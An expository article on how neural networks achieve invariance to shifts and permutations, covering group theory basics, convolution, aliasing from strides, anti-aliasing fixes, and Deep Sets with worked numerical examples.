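# Invariance to shifts and reordering in neural networks: how it is built in, how it is learned, and what it does for generalisation

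## What does it mean for a function to ignore shifts or reordering?

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same when that change is made. A program that detects cats in photographs should be invariant to shifts, so that it gives the same answer when the cat sits further to the left. A program that adds up a list of numbers should be invariant to reordering, since the total doesn't depend on the order in which the numbers arrive. Neural networks learn functions from examples. Designers can build an invariance into a network's structure, or the network can learn it, more or less, in training. The difference affects how many examples the network needs and how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

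### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation turns each input into another input of the same kind. A shift, or translation, moves the whole input along its grid, for instance a picture three pixels to the right. To handle the edges, most theory uses a cyclic shift, in which whatever leaves one end re-enters at the other, so shifting the string 0011 one place to the right gives 1001. Real photographs do not wrap around. According to *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024), their finite size and corner pixels are why conventional convolutional networks, the classic networks for images, respect shifts only approximately.

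A permutation is any reordering of the parts of an input, and cyclic shifts are a small subset of permutations. Four positions have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, of which 4 are cyclic shifts, counting the shift by zero places.

One shift followed by another is also a shift, shifting back undoes a shift, and a shift by zero places does nothing. These three properties make the shifts a group, as *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes it in plain words. The formal definition in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) adds associativity, which transformations satisfy automatically. Every transformation in a group must have an inverse, which is why theorists like the cyclic version. A shift that pushes pixels off the edge of a picture destroys them, and no later shift brings them back. A group is usually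 written G, and |G| is the number of transformations in it, so |G| is 4 for the cyclic shifts of four positions and 24 for their permutations.

A function f is invariant to a group of transformations if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, where g·x is the result of applying g to x. This means that f has the same value for all inputs in an orbit, which is the set of inputs that the group's transformations can reach from a given input. The function is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output.

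The standard examples come from images, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) uses them too. An image classifier gives one label for the whole picture, and that label should be invariant to shifts. An image segmenter marks which pixels belong to the cat, and if the cat moves ten pixels to the left, the marked region has to move by the same amount, so the segmenter should be equivariant. (Books on signal processing often write "shift-invariant" where they mean equivariant, which confuses many newcomers.) For permutations, the sum, maximum and mean of a list are simple invariant functions. Mathematicians call any function that is invariant under every permutation of its inputs a symmetric function. Molecules give examples of both invariance and equivariance. If a chemist relabels the atoms, the total energy stays the same, while the list of forces on the atoms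 is reordered in the same way as the labels.

### A worked example with sixteen strings

There are 16 strings of four binary digits. Cyclic shifts sort them into 6 orbits:

| Strings in the orbit | Size | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 4 | 1 |
| 0011, 0110, 1100, 1001 | 4 | 2 |
| 0101, 1010 | 2 | 2 |
| 0111, 1110, 1101, 1011 | 4 | 3 |
| 1111 | 1 | 4 |

Every shift is a permutation, but permutations can also turn 0011 into 0101 by swapping the two middle digits. This merges the two orbits of strings with two 1s into one orbit of six strings, leaving 5 orbits, one for each possible number of 1s.

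Specifying an arbitrary function on these strings requires 16 values, one per string. A shift-invariant function requires only 6, and a symmetric function 5. Dividing 16 by the four shifts would give 4 values for a shift-invariant function, but it needs 6 because some strings have fewer than four distinct shifts. For example, 0101 returns to itself after two places, and 0000 never changes.

Whether a binary string contains two neighbouring 1s is a shift-invariant property if the last and first digits count as neighbours. It is not symmetric, because 0011 has two neighbouring 1s and 0101, a reordering of it, does not. The number of 1s is symmetric, while the first digit is neither symmetric nor shift-invariant.

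One equivariant function on the same strings replaces each digit with 1 if it differs from the digit on its right and with 0 otherwise, comparing the last digit with the first. It turns 0011 into 0101. If we shift the input one place to the right, to 1001, the output becomes 1010, which is 0101 shifted one place to the right. The sum of the output digits is therefore the same after any shift of the input. It is 2 for every input in the orbit of 0011, and 4 for the inputs 0101 and 1010. Most invariant networks work in a similar way, applying equivariant steps first and then pooling, which combines the values from all positions by a sum, mean or maximum.

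There is also a mechanical way to make any function invariant, group averaging, which replaces f(x) by the mean of f over all transformed copies of x:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g\cdot x).$$

The function that multiplies a string's first digit by its second has an average of 1/4 over the four cyclic shifts of 0011, because only one of them, 1100, begins with two 1s. Its average over the shifts of 0101 is 0. Averaging over all 24 permutations gives 1/6 for both strings, so the average no longer distinguishes them. This loses useful information unless order does not matter.

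### Learning a function from examples

A fully connected network is a chain of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number in the previous layer by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. No weight is tied to any other, so nothing in the network's design encodes that positions 3 and 4 are neighbours or that they are alike. Given enough units, such a network can approximate practically any continuous function, invariant or not.

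Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. The computer then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The aim is generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error.

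Without assumptions about the target function, a learner can need impractically many examples. Bronstein and colleagues give the example of a function of d variables that has a separate bump, pointing up or down, in each of the 2<sup>d</sup> quadrants, so a learner with no example from a quadrant can only guess which way its bump points. Assuming an invariance can reduce the number of examples needed. A learner that knows a function on the sixteen strings is shift-invariant can determine all its values from six noiseless examples, one from each orbit. If it knew nothing about the function, it would need all sixteen.

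Much of the theory about invariance concerns kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network. It uses a kernel K(x, x′), a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and predicts the value at a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with the weights chosen to fit the training answers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that networks with very many units in each layer behave like this in a certain limit. Such a network has so many weights that each one has to move only a tiny distance from its random start for the network to fit the data. Over that distance the output depends almost linearly on the weights, and the amount by which a correction at one input changes the prediction at another stays practically constant throughout training, so it can serve as the kernel. This equivalence makes wide networks far easier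 to analyse, but it requires an unusual scaling of the weights. Under the standard scaling, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes, networks also learn features of their own, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Group averaging can also make a kernel invariant. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) define an invariant kernel as the average similarity between x′ and all transformed copies of x, and kernel regression with it can only produce invariant predictions.

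### The target, the data and the network

People who call a problem "shift-invariant" may mean any of three things. The target function may be invariant, so that a shifted picture of a cat is still labelled a cat. The distribution of inputs may be invariant, so that shifted copies of a picture are as likely as the original. Or the network may be invariant, whether or not the target function and the input distribution are. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers assume the first explicitly but often assume the second only implicitly, although nearly all theorems about the benefits of invariance rely on the second.

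The target can be symmetric when the data and the learned network are not, as the sixteen binary strings of length four show. Suppose the target is the number of 1s, which is symmetric, but the data contain only the sorted strings 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. Counting the 1s fits these examples, but so does the rule "subtract the position of the first 1 from five, and answer 0 if there is none". A network that has learned the second rule makes no mistakes on new inputs from the same source, since they are sorted too, but it answers 4 instead of 1 for the string 1000. Built-in permutation invariance excludes the second rule, and the five examples then determine the answer for all sixteen strings. Built-in shift invariance also excludes it, but the examples don't determine the answer for 0101 or 1010, because neither is a shift of a sorted string.

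The first two facts hold roughly in photographs. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, describe both the labels and the data distribution in most perception tasks as approximately invariant to shifts. The approximation has limits. For example, Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Symmetry Budget* that objects tend to sit near the centre of an image and that light comes from a particular direction.

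Lawrence and colleagues illustrate the gap with rotations, where it is easier to see. Photographs show baseballs at every angle but coffee mugs mostly upright with the handle at the side, though an upside-down mug is still a mug. Lawrence and colleagues regard the digits 6 and 9 as distinct shapes that look alike, so that the target remains invariant and only the data have a preferred orientation. They can cite the high accuracy with which classifiers tell the two apart, but this reading depends on small differences in handwriting. In a typeface where a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, no rotation-invariant function of the pixels can label both correctly, so the target itself is not invariant.

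The second fact can be measured. Lawrence and colleagues randomly transform half of a dataset and train a small network to tell which half an input comes from. If the distribution is invariant, no classifier can do better than 50%. If only one member of each four-member orbit occurs in the data, the best possible score is 87.5%, because one in four transformed inputs is identical to the original. They found strongly preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes. This is again a result about rotations.

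*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures a trained network's invariance by comparing the class probabilities it assigns to an input with those it assigns to a transformed copy, then averaging the discrepancy over many pairs. A discrepancy of zero for every input and every transformation would mean exact invariance, while a small average means that the network is approximately invariant on the inputs tested.

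### Two routes to an invariant network

The first route is to build the invariance into the architecture, so that it holds whatever values the weights take. The main method is weight sharing, which uses the same weights at every position or for every element. Mohammad and colleagues describe choosing an architecture as choosing a group: a convolutional layer corresponds to the group of shifts, Deep Sets (a design for unordered inputs) to the group of permutations, and a fully connected layer to the trivial group, whose single member leaves the input unchanged. In their linear model, a fully connected layer on a signal of length 12 has 144 weights, while a layer that respects all cyclic shifts has 12.

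The second route leaves the weights free and lets the network learn the invariance from data, usually through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. For a classifier, each copy keeps its original label, while for a segmenter, the mask moves with the picture. Augmentation works with any architecture, while Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, describe built-in invariance as specific to each task and requiring a lot of computation. But a network sees only finitely many copies in training, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues stress that the invariance it learns from them is approximate.

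In the neural network literature that Bronstein and colleagues trace, built-in invariance is older than learned invariance. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that single-layer networks face fundamental limits in learning invariants, which became one of the main reasons to study multilayer networks. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 was the first network with shift invariance built in. Each of its units depended on a small neighbourhood of the input. This idea, called locality, came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and co-workers developed the design into the convolutional network.

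The general theory, which extends the question to any group, came later. Jeffrey Wood and John Shawe-Taylor published an account of invariant networks in the language of group theory in 1996, but few researchers cited it. Interest grew after Cohen and Welling replaced the shifts in a convolutional network with larger groups that include rotations and reflections. In 2018 Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi proved that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure, with "convolution" defined to suit that group. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) explains this result in detail.

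## How do convolutional networks use shifts?

The weight sharing in a convolutional network follows from requiring its linear layers to be equivariant to cyclic shifts, because any linear layer with that property is a convolution.

### From equivariance to convolution

Suppose the input x has n positions in a ring, so that position 1 comes after position n. A linear layer computes every output as a weighted sum of all the inputs,

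$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j,$$

and without further restrictions it has n² separate weights. Now shift the input one place to the right. The value that stood at position j moves to position j + 1, where its weight in output i + 1 is $W_{i+1,j+1}$. Equivariance requires output i + 1 to equal what output i was before the shift, when the weight on the same value was $W_{ij}$. This can hold for every possible input only if

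$$W_{i+1,\,j+1} = W_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The weight between an input and an output therefore depends only on the distance and direction from one to the other. With $w_k$ for the weight on the input k places to the right, the layer becomes

$$y_i = \sum_k w_k\,x_{i+k}.$$

The list of weights w is the filter, and the layer applies it at every position. Conversely, any layer of this form is equivariant to a shift by one place, and therefore to every shift, because repeated one-place shifts produce all the others.

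A filter with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$ computes $y_i = x_i + 2x_{i+1}$. It turns the input (0,0,1,2,0,0) into the output (0,2,5,2,0,0), whose third entry is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0,0,0,1,2,0), also shifts the output one place to the right, to (0,0,2,5,2,0).

Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of weights in a layer. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values, so a fully connected layer that turns it into another 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Making the layer equivariant to all 1,024 cyclic shifts of the image, horizontal and vertical combined, leaves 1,024 weights, which form a filter as large as the image. Practical filters are much smaller, often 3 by 3, which leaves 9 weights. This further reduction comes from locality, since a filter as large as the image is just as equivariant. Real layers also have several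 channels, or grids of values. With 3 input colour channels and 64 output channels, the fully connected layer has 201,326,592 weights and the 3 by 3 convolution has 1,728. Weight sharing can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs.

As with the binary strings, pooling over all positions, or global pooling, then gives invariance. In the example, the outputs add up to 9 before and after the shift, and their maximum is 5 both times. Several layers can come before the pooling, as long as each is equivariant, and applying the same non-linear function to each position separately preserves equivariance. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, stress that this guarantee covers every pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training data.

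Some convolutional networks feed their final grid of values into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position, so shifting the grid can change the answer. ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, avoids this problem by using global pooling, but it still isn't invariant to shifts.

### What striding does

Most networks discard outputs along the way. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second output, which saves memory and computation and lets each later unit depend on a larger part of the image. In the running example, keeping the first, third and fifth outputs has this effect:

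| | Original | Shifted one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0,0,1,2,0,0 | 0,0,0,1,2,0 |
| All outputs | 0,2,5,2,0,0 | 0,0,2,5,2,0 |
| Sum and maximum | 9 and 5 | 9 and 5 |
| Every second output | 0,5,0 | 0,2,2 |
| Sum and maximum | 5 and 5 | 4 and 2 |

The peak of 5 falls on a kept position before the shift and on a discarded one after it. A shift by two places would move it to another kept position, so a layer with a stride of 2 still respects even shifts. But strides multiply, so five such layers in a row respect only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. On a cyclic 32 by 32 image, that leaves only the shift by zero places. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier, at 60, so its architecture guarantees invariance for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

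Signal engineers know this effect as aliasing. It is also why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards: the camera takes too few pictures per turn. According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal if there are at least two of them for each cycle of its fastest variation. Azulay and Weiss connect this to pooling. If the discarded outputs can be interpolated from the kept ones, then

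$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i),$$

where r(x) is the output at position x, the $x_i$ are the kept positions, and B is a fixed interpolation function. Summing both sides over all x gives every kept output the same total weight, so the sum of the kept outputs is a fixed fraction of the sum of all outputs, and that sum does not change under shifts. A filter that responds over a broad area can satisfy the condition. A filter that responds only when a feature is exactly centred cannot, because its output is a narrow spike that the stride may skip.

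### How much trained networks changed their answers

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on six trained classifiers of the late 2010s, taken from two software packages, using 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object. They moved each picture by one pixel, without searching for a shift that would fool the network, and counted how often the network's top answer changed. In one version they took a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it there. The results varied a lot between packages. One copy of ResNet-50 changed its answer for 14% of the cropped squares and 29% of the small pictures on black, and the other copy for 6% and 20%.

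These networks had seen randomly positioned crops in training, so they could have learned the invariance. Azulay and Weiss argue that they learned it only for pictures like those in the training set, where photographers had mostly centred their subject and filled the frame with it. Two results support this. A one-pixel change altered roughly 10% of answers when the embedded picture was close to 220 pixels wide, and 30% when it was 100 pixels wide. Among cropped photographs, the networks hardly ever changed their answers on those that closely resembled their nearest training images, but changed nearly 30% of them on the least typical ones. Using different training data, Biscione and Bowers (2020) made an ordinary convolutional network largely shift-invariant by pretraining it, as reported in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*.

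### Blurring, and choosing which outputs to keep

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed where to add the blur in a network. For example, max pooling with a stride takes the maximum over every small window and then discards most of the results, so Zhang placed the blur between these two steps.

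Blurring helps in the running example by making the totals match. It replaces each output with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so the original outputs become (0.5, 2.25, 3.5, 2.25, 0.5, 0), and the kept ones are (0.5, 3.5, 0.5). For the shifted input, the kept ones are (0, 2.25, 2.25). Both add up to 4.5, because the blur divides every value equally between odd and even positions. The two lists still differ, though, and the next layer can magnify the difference. If it subtracts 3 from every value and replaces negative results with zero, the total is 0.5 for the original and 0 for the shifted copy. Azulay and Weiss pointed out that blurring would be enough in a purely linear network, but that the non-linear steps after it can bring the aliasing back.

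Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that receive the same label at two random shifts. On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50 from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring removes information. Doubling the network's depth instead improved consistency by only 0.6 points. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten categories. Blurring raised consistency there from 88.1% to 98.1% for a network trained without shifted images, and from 96.6% to 98.8% for one trained with them. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filter, consistency fell again because the training objective did not reward it.

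Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks in the 2019 journal version of their paper. When the inputs were small pictures on a black background, shifting the picture by one pixel still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents an exact solution. A stride of 2 can keep either the odd or the even positions, and a one-place shift of the input swaps the two sets. The paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever set has the larger norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In the running example, the odd positions hold (0,5,0) and the even ones (2,2,0), so the layer keeps (0,5,0). After the shift, the odd positions hold (0,2,2) and the even ones (0,5,0), so it keeps (0,5,0) again. In general, the kept values may move along the grid, but global pooling removes that difference.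 Images have four such sets, and the layer keeps the one with the largest norm. Later non-linear steps do not break the invariance, because they receive the same values before and after the shift.

In tests with cyclic shifts and filters that wrap around the edges, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.9% to 100%, and its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. On ImageNet, its consistency rose from 80.4% to 100%. The networks saw no shifted images in training, and their consistency was perfect even before training. The only exceptions were in two variants that also used blurring, where two sets had equal norms for a few of the 50,000 ImageNet test images (2 images in one variant and 10 in the other).

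Chaman and Dokmanić also turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. The consistency of a network with strong blurring fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, and that of a network trained on shifted copies fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. Adaptive sampling stayed at 100%, but its accuracy dropped to 45%, about as low as the others, so it gave the same wrong answer at every position for the images it misclassified. Invariance alone is easy to achieve. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network that always outputs zero. The paper replaces adaptive sampling's fixed largest-norm rule with a choice that the network learns in training.

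The most direct way to make a convolutional network invariant to shifts is to remove its strides. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as its strided counterpart, at 80%. For larger images, the extra computation makes this impractical. Zhang calculated that removing the strides from one standard network would multiply the computation in its later blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256, whereas blurring added at most 12% to its running time.

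### Newer networks and fractional shifts

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, have the same problem. They begin by reducing the image to a coarser grid of patches, which is effectively a large stride. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small vision transformer, XCiT-Nano, on ImageNet with cyclic shifts. The standard model's prediction stayed the same after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts. Its accuracy was 70.4% on unshifted images, but 50.9% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly at every shift on a grid.

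In the same tests, adaptive sampling brought consistency to 100% for whole-pixel shifts but only to 87.5% for half-pixel shifts, and it lowered accuracy by two points. Objects in front of a real camera don't move by whole pixels, and a half-pixel shift produces new pixel values, so the sets of positions no longer match exactly. A redesigned model that suppresses aliasing throughout reached a consistency of 99.2% for whole-pixel shifts and 98.7% for half-pixel shifts, with an accuracy of 70.5%.

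Older convolutional networks are still used, for example in LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) starts from the same finding as the 2018 work, that a one-pixel shift can completely change the output of networks such as ResNet.

### What the border gives away

Because these experiments use wrap-around, they miss another source of error, the edges of real images. Most networks surround an image with zeros so that the filter can be applied at the edges. For example, when the filter $y_i = x_i + 2x_{i+1}$ is applied to six positions with a zero after the last, a single 1 in the second position gives (2,1,0,0,0,0), with a maximum of 2. A 1 in any later position also gives a maximum of 2. But a 1 in the first position gives (1,0,0,0,0,0), with a maximum of 1, because the output that would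 have held the 2 lies outside the image. Global pooling therefore does not remove all information about position.

Networks can learn to use edge effects to tell where something is in an image. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with a single convolutional layer and global max pooling to report where in an image a patch was. It classified the locations perfectly, whereas a shift-invariant network would have given the same answer for every location. In deeper networks the effect extends into the interior of the image, because the outputs of later layers depend on regions several times the size of the image.

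Image borders also limit how consistent predictions are with adaptive sampling. Chaman and Dokmanić padded CIFAR-10 images with zeros and shifted them by cropping, as is usual in practice. With adaptive sampling alone, consistency was between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. Even if the stride introduces no errors, small differences at the edges spread inwards from layer to layer.

### What an exactly invariant network cannot do

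A network with exact shift invariance gives two shifted copies of an image the same label, regardless of the network's size or how long it trains. There are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 ways to assign one of two labels to each of the sixteen binary strings of length four. A shift-invariant network can produce at most 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 of them, because the strings form six orbits under cyclic shifts.

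This changes the usual question about memorisation capacity, which is how large a network must be to fit any set of N examples with any labels. For an invariant network the answer can be that no size is enough. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, therefore ask how large the network must be for a particular dataset with two classes. They measure the distance between two images after shifting one of them to match the other as closely as possible,

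$$d(x,y) = \min_{g}\,\lVert x - g\cdot y\rVert,$$

so that shifted copies are at distance zero. They then cover each class with balls in this distance. A ball may be large if its centre is far from the other class but must be small near the boundary between them. The number of balls, rather than the number of examples, determines the size of the network.

The proof gives an algorithm for building the network. The first layer consists of random filters. The algorithm then picks a random example of the positive class and constructs a second-layer filter that responds to nearby examples and their shifted copies, but to nothing in the negative class. It removes the examples this filter covers and repeats until none are left. Global max pooling makes the network invariant to shifts. With enough random filters, the construction succeeds with high probability and needs at most as many second-layer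 filters as there are balls covering the positive class.

Invariance brought little benefit on standard datasets. The invariant network needed fewer second-layer units than a fully connected network built in the same way for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and slightly more for CIFAR-10. It had more weights in both cases because each second-layer filter was very large. Dirksen and colleagues suspect the benefit was small because preprocessing had already centred the objects in both datasets, leaving few shifts to exploit. When they added copies of every image at four horizontal positions, the fully connected network needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units for MNIST and 3.92 times as many for CIFAR-10, close to the group's size of four. In the comparison without added copies, they used a first-layer stride of 2 for CIFAR-10, which reduces the number of weights but limits the invariance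 to shifts by multiples of two pixels.

### Invariance to small transformations only

For some tasks full invariance discards too much, as with rotations of the digits 6 and 9, though a slight tilt should not change a digit's label. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, propose a kind of pooling that ignores small transformations and preserves large ones. They split a group G into a smaller group Λ, which the layer will respect exactly, and a set H, the transversal, such that every transformation in G is a unique combination of one from Λ and one from H. The layer then takes the maximum over H only:

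$$\Xi(F)(\lambda) = \max_{h \in H} F(\lambda h),$$

where F holds one value for each transformation in G.

Ordinary max pooling is the special case for shifts. With six positions, Λ can contain the shifts by 0, 2 and 4 places and H the shifts by 0 and 1. Pooling (0,2,5,2,0,0) in pairs gives (2,5,0). Shifting the input by two places moves this result one place, to (0,2,5), while shifting it by one place changes the result to (0,5,2). King and colleagues prove that when the input moves, each pooled value changes by at most a constant times the distance. The constant is larger for steeper filters and larger pooling regions, so the bound is weak for the sharp filters that cause the worst aliasing. The bound also applies only to single pooled values on a continuous plane, not to a whole network's decisions.

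These experiments test rotations rather than shifts. The network applies each filter at twelve angles, 30 degrees apart, and takes the maximum within each group of three neighbouring angles. This leaves four values, so the network can still distinguish larger rotations. In one task, it classified ellipses as closer to horizontal or to vertical. With 8,000 training images it scored 98.7%, about the same as a conventional convolutional network. With 400 images it scored 97.2%, while the conventional network scored 48.9%, about chance, with or without rotated copies of the training images. The comparison with augmentation is a little unfair because the copies were rotated by up to 60 degrees but kept their original labels, which made some labels wrong.

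King and colleagues also trained a network to predict from satellite images which tropical cyclones would strengthen rapidly. It identified 35% of these cases, compared with 25% for a convolutional network trained with rotated copies, and 31% of its alarms were correct, compared with 28%.

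## How do networks that read sets ignore order?

A laser scanner returns a cloud of points, and a molecule is a collection of atoms. Neither has a first or last member, but a computer has to store it as a list, and a fully connected network has separate weights for each place in the list. Ten elements can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. Networks for sets give the same answer for all of them and, like convolutional networks, they do it by sharing weights. (In this field a "set" may contain repeats, such as {2,5,5}, which mathematicians would call a multiset.)

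### Two weights per layer

The argument that turns a shift-equivariant linear layer into a convolution also works for permutations. Equivariance to a permutation π requires the weight between positions π(i) and π(j) to equal the weight between i and j. Some permutation moves any position to any other, so every position must have the same weight on its own value. Some permutation also moves any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining weights must be equal too. The layer becomes

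$$y_i = \lambda\,x_i + \gamma \sum_j x_j,$$

with only two weights, λ and γ, however long the list is, whereas a layer that respects only cyclic shifts has one for each position. With λ = 3 and γ = −1, the list (2,5,5) becomes (−6,3,3), and its reordering (5,2,5) becomes (3,−6,3).

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that no other linear layer is permutation-equivariant, and tested such layers on an odd-one-out task. Each set contained 16 photographs of faces, of which 15 shared two attributes and one had neither. A convolutional network followed by three permutation-equivariant layers found the odd face in 75% of the test sets. With fully connected layers of the same size instead, accuracy was about 6.3%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was no better on the 18,000 training sets, so this network failed to learn the task rather than learning it and failing to generalise.

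### Adding up the elements

For a single answer about the whole set, Zaheer and colleagues use the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

A function φ turns each element into a vector separately. The network adds up these vectors, and a second function ρ computes the answer from the total. Since addition gives the same total in any order, the answer is invariant to reordering whatever φ and ρ are. In practice both are neural networks trained together by gradient descent.

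Suppose φ(x) = (1, x, x²). Then φ maps the elements of {2, 5, 5} to (1, 2, 4), (1, 5, 25) and (1, 5, 25), which add up to (3, 12, 54). These are the number of elements, their sum and the sum of their squares. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so ρ can calculate it as 54/3 − (12/3)² = 18 − 16 = 2.

A symmetric function of n binary digits depends only on the number of 1s, so φ(x) = x is enough. A learner that can choose its own inputs can identify the function with n + 1 queries.

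### Why the form covers every symmetric function

The total can contain enough information to reconstruct the set. The set {2,5} has the sum 7 and the sum of squares 29. The product of the two numbers must be (7² − 29)/2 = 10, so they are the solutions of

$$t^2 - 7t + 10 = 0,$$

which are 2 and 5. Once ρ has recovered the set, it can apply any symmetric function to it.

Three numbers also require the sum of their cubes. For {2,5,5} the three sums are 12, 54 and 258, and they determine the polynomial t³ − 12t² + 45t − 50, whose roots are 2, 5 and 5. In general, Newton's identities convert the first M power sums of M numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are those numbers. The roots change continuously with the coefficients, so ρ is continuous if the target function is. Every continuous symmetric function of M numbers therefore has the sum form, with the same φ(x) = (x,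 x², …, x<sup>M</sup>) for every target.

In the proof, only ρ depends on the target function f, and ρ must in effect solve a polynomial equation and then compute f. The proof shows that a suitable ρ exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

### How long the summed vector must be

The sets {2,5,5} and {3,3,6} have the same count, sum and sum of squares, so both have the summary (3,12,54). They have the same variance but different maxima, 5 and 6, so no ρ can compute the maximum from this summary. The count is 3 for every set of three numbers, so only the sum and the sum of squares can distinguish such sets, and no φ with two coordinates is enough for every target. In *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) used the maximum to prove that a summed vector for sets of M numbers needs M coordinates to cover every continuous symmetric function.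 They also proved that M coordinates are enough.

A network that sums φ(x) over the elements of a set and applies ρ to the total, with φ and ρ continuous, can give the exact maximum of every set of up to M numbers only if the total has at least M coordinates. Two sets of M numbers with the same total must have the same maximum, because the output depends only on the total. Removing that maximum from both sets lowers both totals by the same amount, so the remaining sets also have equal totals and the same maximum. Repeating this until no elements remain shows that the two sets are identical. The total is therefore a continuous function that assigns a different point to every sorted list of M numbers, which a theorem of topology rules out if the total has fewer than M coordinates.

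This argument, which had already appeared in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019), concerns exact results. Approximating the maximum is much easier, since a single summed number is enough:

$$\max(X) \approx \frac{1}{a}\log \sum_{x \in X} e^{ax}.$$

With a = 10, this gives 5.07 for {2,5,5} and 6.00 for {3,3,6}. The error is at most log(M)/a, so a larger a makes it as small as desired.

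Other functions are hard to approximate too. Wagstaff and colleagues consider the largest minus the middle plus the smallest of three numbers between −1 and 1. If a sum-based network's summed vector has only two coordinates, its worst-case error on this function is at least 1, no better than always answering 0. A program that sorts the numbers first can compute the function with three fixed weights.

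The limit depends on φ and ρ being continuous. Otherwise, one number can encode a whole set. If all possible elements are numbered and φ maps element c to 4<sup>−c</sup>, the set containing elements 1 and 3 has the total 0.265625, whose base-4 digits show which elements are present. Zaheer and colleagues used this encoding for elements from a countable collection. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that no real computer could use it for, say, sets of 256-by-256-pixel greyscale images. There are 2<sup>524,288</sup> such images, so most of them would change the total by far less than any computer can register.

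In practice, M is only a rough guide to how many coordinates a network needs. Computing the sum of a set takes only one coordinate, whatever the set's size, but a network with exactly M coordinates may be hard to train. Wagstaff and colleagues advise using a longer vector for larger sets.

### Elements with several coordinates

Points in space have three coordinates, and elements in other applications may have hundreds. Taking power sums of each coordinate separately loses track of which values belong together. The sets {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(0,1), (1,0)} both have the values 0 and 1 in each coordinate, so their separate power sums are identical. Adding the product of the two coordinates to φ distinguishes them, because it sums to 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. But the number of mixed products grows exponentially with the size of the set and the number of coordinates.

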